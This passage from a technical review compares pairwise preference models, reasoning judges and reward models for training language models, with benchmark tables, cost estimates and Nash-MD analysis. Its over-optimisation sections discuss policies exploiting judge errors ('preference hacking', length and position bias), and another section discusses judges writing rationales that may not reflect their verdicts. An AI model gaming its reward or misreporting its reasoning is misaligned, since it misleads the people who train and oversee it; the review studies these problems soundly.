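| Untrained, direct choice | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained, majority of 32 analyses | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Trained, direct choice | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained, one analysis | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Trained, majority of 32 analyses | 73.6% | 82.6% |

Writing an analysis before choosing helped the untrained model a lot. After training, the model that chose directly did just as well on UltraFeedback, and on RewardBench it scored only 0.3 points lower than the model that wrote a single analysis. Nearly all of the remaining advantage came from voting.

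The gain was much larger on reasoning problems unlike the training data. When Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract instead, the reasoning model scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the direct-choice model scored 70.8%. Voting accounts for some of this 16-point gap, but it raised the reasoning model's overall RewardBench score by only about five points.

J1's results also suggest that reasoning helps more with judging correctness than with predicting human preferences. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on PPE's pairs with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on PPE's human preferences from Chatbot Arena. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model scored 68.3% on those human preferences, though it was trained on different data.

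Feng and colleagues found that reasoning could make judges less accurate. They trained pairwise judges from four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with no fine-tuning before GRPO. On Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, the reasoning judges scored between 61.0% and 65.3%, while direct-choice models from the same bases scored between 67.1% and 68.7%. On maths, the reasoning judges scored at most 53.7%, close to chance, while the direct-choice models scored at least 71.9%.

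Scores near chance on maths suggest that training failed, since J1's smaller model reached 70.0% on PPE's maths pairs. But the missing fine-tuning stage may not fully explain the low scores. *RM-R1* (2025) describes its family of judges as excelling at tasks that demand rigorous reasoning. Feng and colleagues tested a released RM-R1 model, which had gone through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it scored 55.0% on the same maths test. Further training on their data raised this only to 55.9%.

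Reading both responses together is also less clearly an advantage once a model can reason. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that analyses and scores one response at a time. With 70 billion parameters and 32 samples, it reached 74.8% on PPE's checkable pairs, slightly above the pairwise version's 73.7%, but on human preferences it scored 65.1%, below the pairwise version's 67.0%. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 69.1% over several benchmarks for a judge that scores responses separately under a shared rubric. Two reasoning judges with 32 billion parameters, one of them RM-R1, averaged about 66%. The rubric judge could also use tools, which may explain its lead.

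### Added tokens

A direct-choice model produces one label token per comparison. J1's pairwise analyses settled at about 500 tokens during training, and the model generates these tokens one after another. Judging a pair in both orders takes about 1,000 tokens, or about 32,000 with 32 votes in each order. Taking 32 votes in a single order raised J1's overall accuracy on PPE by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger.

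Some judges write so much that a token limit can lower their accuracy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge whose score on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, drops from 88.3% to 83.7% under a limit of 4,096 tokens. The score drops because some analyses end before reaching a verdict. A developer who sets a limit to save money should therefore measure accuracy under that limit.

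### Whether the analysis reflects the choice

Training on verdicts doesn't require the written analysis to explain how the model reached its verdict. A model could form a preference while reading the responses and then write a plausible case for it.

The analysis clearly has some influence on the verdict. Prompting the untrained Llama model to write one raised its accuracy by about 15 points, and different analyses of the same pair can end in different verdicts, which is why voting helps. Yet when only the order of the responses changed, J1's larger model reversed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs and wrote a case for the other response. Whitehouse and colleagues used no random sampling in this test, so the order must have affected the outcome, regardless of the reasons written in the analyses.

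*Judging the Justification* (2026) likewise warns that a rationale may not faithfully support the verdict. It addresses this by training on pairs of analyses that reach the same correct verdict but differ in how well they justify it. This trains the model to cite sound evidence and cover the important points, which a reward for the verdict alone does not do. A better-argued analysis could still be justifying a choice the model had already made. To test for that, a developer can replace the analysis with one that favours the other response and read the label token again. If the choice stays the same, it didn't depend on what the model wrote.

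## Measured accuracy, running cost and use in training language models

Few projects have trained a pairwise model and a reward model on the same comparisons. Munos and colleagues did so for summaries, using 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy peaked at about 0.78 for the pairwise model and 0.76 for the reward model. The two models have the same size and nearly the same read-out, so the most likely cause of the gap is that the pairwise model reads both responses together. However, the gap is small, and part of it could be chance.

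Dong and colleagues trained both types from Llama 3 8B Instruct on MIX2 and tested them on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues later compared a reward model with GPM, their model that embeds each response separately. They trained both from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection.

| RewardBench category | Reward model, MIX2 | Pairwise model, MIX2 | Reward model, Skywork | GPM, Skywork |
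|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% | 88.55% | 93.58% |
| Difficult chat | 65.1% | 65.8% | 85.75% | 87.50% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% | 91.49% | 91.08% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 94.7% | 96.47% | 95.44% |
| Average | 84.7% | 87.1% | 90.56% | 91.90% |

On MIX2, the pairwise model's clearest advantage is in reasoning, where it made fewer than half as many errors as the reward model. This category consists of maths and code, where two solutions may differ in a single step, so reading them together plausibly helps. It may not explain the whole gain, though, because the two models also had different learning rates, batch sizes and read-outs. The reward model leads on chat by only four of RewardBench's 358 ordinary chat prompts, which is too small a difference to separate the models.

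GPM, by contrast, gains in chat and scores slightly lower in reasoning. It doesn't read the responses together, so its gains must have another source, such as its more flexible output. Zhang and colleagues tried four embedding sizes, and the table shows the one with the best RewardBench average. With the smallest embedding, GPM's lead in average score shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.8. The lead was much larger when they started from Gemma 2B, where the reward model averaged 74.85% and GPM between 80.33% and 82.29%, depending on the embedding size.

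The choice of data seems to matter more than the type of model. The Skywork reward model scored higher than the MIX2 pairwise model on reasoning and in average score, with less than a tenth as many training pairs, though its base model was also slightly newer.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores above 90% on the test, which leaves little room to tell better models apart. RewardBench 2, a harder successor from 2025, mostly asks for the best of four responses. None of these three comparisons covers it, and scores from unrelated projects are hard to compare because the models differ in base, size and data. A pairwise model's score would also depend on whether the tester chooses among the four responses by comparing every pair, which takes six comparisons per prompt, or by running a tournament, which takes three. J1's two versions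 had mixed results on PPE, another newer test, so those results don't settle the question either.

### The cost of ranking several responses

A reward model ranks K responses in K passes, while a pairwise model needs K(K − 1)/2 passes to compare every pair once, or K(K − 1) to compare every pair in both orders. For 8 responses, the counts are 8, 28 and 56. For 64 responses, they are 64, 2,016 and 4,032.

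Each pairwise pass also reads more text. The table gives the cost of judging 8 responses of 1,000 tokens each to a prompt of 500 tokens:

| Method | Passes | Tokens read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 8 | 12,000 | A score for each response |
| GPM | 8 | 12,000 | A probability for every pair |
| Pairwise model, every pair, one order | 28 | 70,000 | A probability for every pair |
| Pairwise model, every pair, both orders | 56 | 140,000 | The same, averaged over both orders |
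| Pairwise model, fixed opponent, both orders | 16 | 40,000 | A win probability for each response |
| Pairwise model, knockout tournament, both orders | 14 | 35,000 | One winner |

A judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning per comparison would also have to generate 28,000 tokens for the 56 passes.

Of the ways to use an ordinary pairwise model, the tournament takes the least compute, but a single mistake can eliminate the best response. With eight candidates, the best one has to win three matches. If it wins each with probability 0.8, it wins the tournament about half the time. If the preferences form a cycle, the winner also depends on how the candidates are paired.

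Some training methods need the worst response as well as the best. A second tournament among the four first-round losers, in which the loser of each comparison advances, finds the worst response and raises the total from 7 comparisons to 10. A sorting algorithm can rank all eight responses in at most 17 comparisons. It assumes transitivity, so if A beats B and B beats C, it places A above C without comparing them.

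Comparing every response with one fixed opponent also keeps the number of comparisons proportional to K. The opponent should be similar in quality to the responses. Against a very weak opponent, a good response might win with probability 0.98 and a better one with probability 0.99, and a small error in either number could reverse their order.

Dong and colleagues had both a reward model and a pairwise model, but used the reward model to rank their policy's responses for three reasons. It took fewer passes. They had seen strong length bias in early experiments, and found it easier to subtract a length penalty from a score. The reward model was also about as accurate as the pairwise model except in reasoning. The second reason seems weaker than the first, because a developer can correct a pairwise model's log-odds similarly, by subtracting a multiple of the difference in length.

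### Three ways to train a policy

The simplest way to use a pairwise model in training is to have it pick the better response in new pairs generated by the policy, as in SLiC-HF, and then train the policy on the winners and losers, for example with DPO. The updated policy then generates new pairs, and the process repeats.

A small preference model can help train a much larger policy. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 project by Hoang Tran that used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, to label responses from a Mistral model with 7 billion. The resulting policy scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 17.1% for the original Mistral model. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The scores are length-controlled win rates, which correct for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour longer answers.

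A label records only the winner, so a narrow preference counts as much as a clear one. The second approach uses the probability itself as a reward. The developer chooses a fixed opponent policy, such as the policy before training, and maximises

P(π ≻ opponent) − τ KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average probability that a response from the policy π beats one from the opponent. KL(π, π₀) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting version π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to π₀.

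Zhang and colleagues replace the win probability with its log-odds, which can change which answer is best. Suppose answer A beats half of the opponent's responses with probability 0.999 and the other half with probability 0.1. Its average win probability is 0.55, and its average log-odds are 2.4. Answer B beats every response with probability 0.8, which gives log-odds of 1.4. Maximising the average win probability favours B, while maximising the average log-odds favours A. With log-odds, a policy gains reward by making a near-certain win even more certain, so a preference model that is overconfident on some pairs could have a large effect on training.

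The third approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium. Munos and colleagues write the objective, before adding a penalty for moving away from π₀, as

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

The chosen policy π is the one with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent π′. No policy can win more than half the time against every opponent, because each policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. In the earlier example with three groups of annotators, the equilibrium policy writes each of the three responses a third of the time.

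### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, the optimisation method it builds on. At each step, the policy writes a response y, and an opponent writes y′. Training then moves the policy's weights in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) × [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. The term in brackets determines how far they move, and if it is negative, they move the opposite way. Subtracting 1/2 leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy.

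Suppose the pairwise model gives y a probability of 0.73, so the first two terms leave 0.23, and the policy is 22,000 times as likely to write y as it was before training. Small changes in the probability of each token can produce a ratio this large, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. With τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 0.08 and the bracket equals 0.15. Training still makes y more probable, but by less than it would without the penalty.

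The opponent is a blend of the current policy and its starting version. For each token, its probability is proportional to

π^(1 − m) × π₀^m,

where m is a number between 0 and 1. If the current policy gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the starting policy gives each 0.5, a blend with m = 0.125 gives 0.87 and 0.13. With m = 0, the policy plays against itself. With m = 1, it plays against the fixed starting policy.

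Munos and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. After T steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). This bound gives little assurance about their own training runs. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, it is about 12.5, which allows the policy to be very far from the equilibrium. The proof also assumes a separate adjustable probability for every response, which a neural network doesn't have.

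### Results on summaries

Munos and colleagues compared their Nash-MD policies with a policy trained on their reward model's scores. They used PaLM 2 Large instead of human judges.

| Training | Preferred to the starting policy | Preferred to the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (m = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
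| Nash-MD, m = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed opponent (m = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

PaLM 2 preferred the best Nash-MD policy to the reward-trained one in 59.8% of cases. The sampling error is only about two points, but this figure is the highest of six. The four Nash-MD policies with m up to 0.5 average 54.5%, and their scores rise and fall irregularly, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also affect the scores.

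Munos and colleagues warn that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly because one was trained with a pairwise model and the other with a reward model. The pairwise model was slightly more accurate, so some of the advantage could come from that accuracy rather than from the Nash objective. They present the experiment as an illustration of the method, not as proof that it is superior.

The policy trained against a fixed opponent did badly, even though it was trained only to beat the starting policy. Under the pairwise model, it scored 0.933 against the starting policy, the lowest of any trained policy. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy learned to exploit the pairwise model's errors on responses from that one opponent. The low score counts against this explanation, because exploiting those errors should have earned a high score under the same model.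 Another possible cause is that once a policy beats its opponent almost every time, nearly all its responses get a reward close to 1, so the reward no longer distinguishes better responses from worse ones.

### Longer responses

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with GPM and with reward models. They used two sizes of judge, two training methods and three rounds of training, which gives twelve matched comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy trained with GPM had the higher raw win rate in all twelve, but it also wrote longer responses each time, by as much as 65%. After correction for length, it was ahead in only two. Its advantage in raw win rate may therefore come mostly from length.

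Higher reward model accuracy on RewardBench also didn't reliably produce a better policy. The small reward model scored 74.85% and the large one 90.56%. After three rounds with one training method, the policy trained with the small model had the higher length-controlled win rate, 42.21% against 40.37%. With the other method, the policy trained with the large model had the higher rate, 42.55% against 40.01%.

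In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used GPM without this growth in length. Their GPM has three planes, each comparing responses differently. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. Within each plane, the method averages each response's scores against the other seven and rescales the averages as GRPO rescales rewards. It then takes a weighted sum of the three results, using GPM's weights for the prompt, and updates the policy as in GRPO.

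Suppose the scores from one plane mostly reflect length and have a standard deviation of 2, while those from another mostly reflect accuracy and have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the raw scores are added, a response one standard deviation above average in length and one below in accuracy gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so training would favour it. If each plane's scores are first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and then weighted equally, the same response gets 1 − 1 = 0.

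The method also monitors how much each plane contributes to the differences between responses. If one plane's share rises too far above its initial level, the method reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the trained policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A policy trained by GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size reached 41.92%, with responses that were 18% longer. The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered:

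- With one plane instead of three, the win rate fell to 44.21%.
- Rescaling all the planes together instead of separately cost about 4 points and made responses 32% longer.
- Turning off the monitoring cost 3.67 points after three passes through the prompts and 8.65 points after five.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from having several planes. This doesn't show that cyclic preferences matter, because three ordinary reward models with separate rescaling might give a similar benefit. Umer and colleagues didn't include that baseline. They argue that their method can reject a policy that improves one quality at the expense of the others, but their proof assumes that the weighted losses on the other qualities exceed the weighted gain, which is equivalent to the conclusion. A single score that weighs the qualities sensibly would also reject the policy.

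The method also beat GRPO with a reward model on three other benchmarks, though the margins are harder to interpret. On Arena-Hard v2, for instance, its win rate was 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for GRPO with a reward model. The AlpacaEval result is strong but depends on an automated judge, one starting policy and one collection of training comparisons.

### Over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when further training raises its score under the judge but makes its responses worse. This can happen even if the judge's errors are random. Suppose eight responses are all as good as a fixed opponent, and the judge's log-odds for each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the eight log-odds averages about 0.71, so the judge gives the selected response a win probability of about 0.67 when the true value is 0.50. Policy training repeats this kind of selection thousands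 of times, and the policy can learn which features of a text produce favourable errors. Position bias is one error that a policy can exploit.

Tang and colleagues studied the problem with their two pairwise models. The large one supplied labels in place of human annotators, and the small one was trained on those labels and judged the policy's responses during training. At regular intervals, the researchers used the large model to compare the policy with a strong baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

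Tang and colleagues ran the experiment on summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena. In all four, the policy's win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. They think the small judge's falling accuracy on the policy's new responses partly explains the decline.

Policies trained directly on the large model's labels, without a small judge, also over-optimised. They improved and then got worse, and their best results were lower than those of policies trained with the judge. To test whether a wider range of responses explained this difference, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs and labels from a run with the small judge, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. This helped little on most tasks, so judging fresh responses as the policy changes seems to help.

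The experiment had no Bradley-Terry reward model for comparison, so it can't show whether pairwise models are easier or harder to exploit. Tang and colleagues mention such a comparison as a more carefully controlled test. Their setup may also understate the problem, because the large model can't reveal faults it shares with the small one.

### Why a pairwise model may have more errors to exploit

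*Can You Trust Your Preference Models* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) gives a theoretical reason why pairwise models may be easier to exploit. In its example, annotators compare K responses to one prompt, labeling each pair n times. Each response has a true score r, and the probability that response i is preferred to response j is 1/2 + r_i − r_j. This formula is linear, unlike the logistic one in Bradley-Terry.

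One method estimates each pair's probability from that pair's labels alone. The other uses all the comparisons that involve a response to estimate its score, then calculates the probabilities from the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

- √(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n)) for the separate estimates,
- √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²)) for the scores.

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the two bounds are 0.19 and 0.11 for 8 responses, and 0.25 and 0.04 for 100 responses.

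This result compares upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is larger. But in this example we can also calculate the typical error directly. If all the true probabilities are close to one half, estimating each pair separately makes the standard error of a single pair's estimate √(K/2) times as large. With 8 responses and 100 labels per pair, it is 0.05 instead of 0.025.

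The argument still gives little indication of how much worse a real pairwise model would be. A neural network shares its parameters across all pairs, so it doesn't learn each pair separately. The example also assumes that a true score exists, which is impossible when preferences form a cycle.

### Searching for the model's errors

Formenti and colleagues propose finding comparisons that a preference model gets wrong before a policy can exploit the errors. People could then label those comparisons, and the developer could add them to the training data. Finding likely errors is difficult without already knowing the right answers.

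Their solution is to train several models on different data and look for comparisons on which the models disagree. They trained five preference models with GPM's architecture on separate groups of prompts from UltraFeedback, using labels from another language model. On new prompts, the average prediction of the five models picked the wrong response in 24.3% of comparisons. This error rate was 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons with the highest variance among the five predictions, and 8.0% in the tenth with the lowest.

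They then trained two language models to search for disagreement among the five models. The Leader writes a response meant to keep the five in agreement, whatever alternative it is compared with. The Follower reads that response and writes an alternative intended to make them disagree. The researchers call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

A simpler measure of uncertainty, how close the average prediction is to one half, was better than variance at identifying errors in existing comparisons. But if this measure were the Follower's objective, the Follower could maximise it by copying the Leader's response, since every GPM gives two identical responses a probability of exactly 0.5. The variance of those predictions is zero, so the Follower gains nothing by copying when variance is the objective.

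To test the method, Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that flagged the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement when both models were untrained. After training, the same threshold flagged 33.7% of comparisons. The share of all comparisons that were both flagged and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

This doesn't necessarily make the search a good use of human labels. Only 29.7% of the flagged comparisons from the trained pair were errors, while the figures imply about 44% for the untrained pair. Even without flagging, 34.3% of the untrained pair's comparisons were errors, compared with 19.4% of the trained pair's. If labels cost much more than generating text, a developer would find more errors per label by generating extra responses with the untrained models and labelling the flagged ones. The trained pair could still be useful if its errors resemble the ones a policy would exploit,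 but the experiment doesn't test this. Formenti and colleagues also haven't tested whether correcting the errors makes the preference model more robust.

The Leader wrote competitive responses, although its training never rewarded it for being preferred. On 500 new prompts, a language-model judge preferred its responses 54.9% of the time over those of a policy trained with Nash-MD. Both policies started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the Nash-MD policy learned from a single preference model. One possible explanation is that avoiding disagreement keeps a policy away from responses that the preference models judge poorly. But the comparison doesn't include the starting model, so it is unclear whether the Leader improved or the Nash-MD policy got worse.
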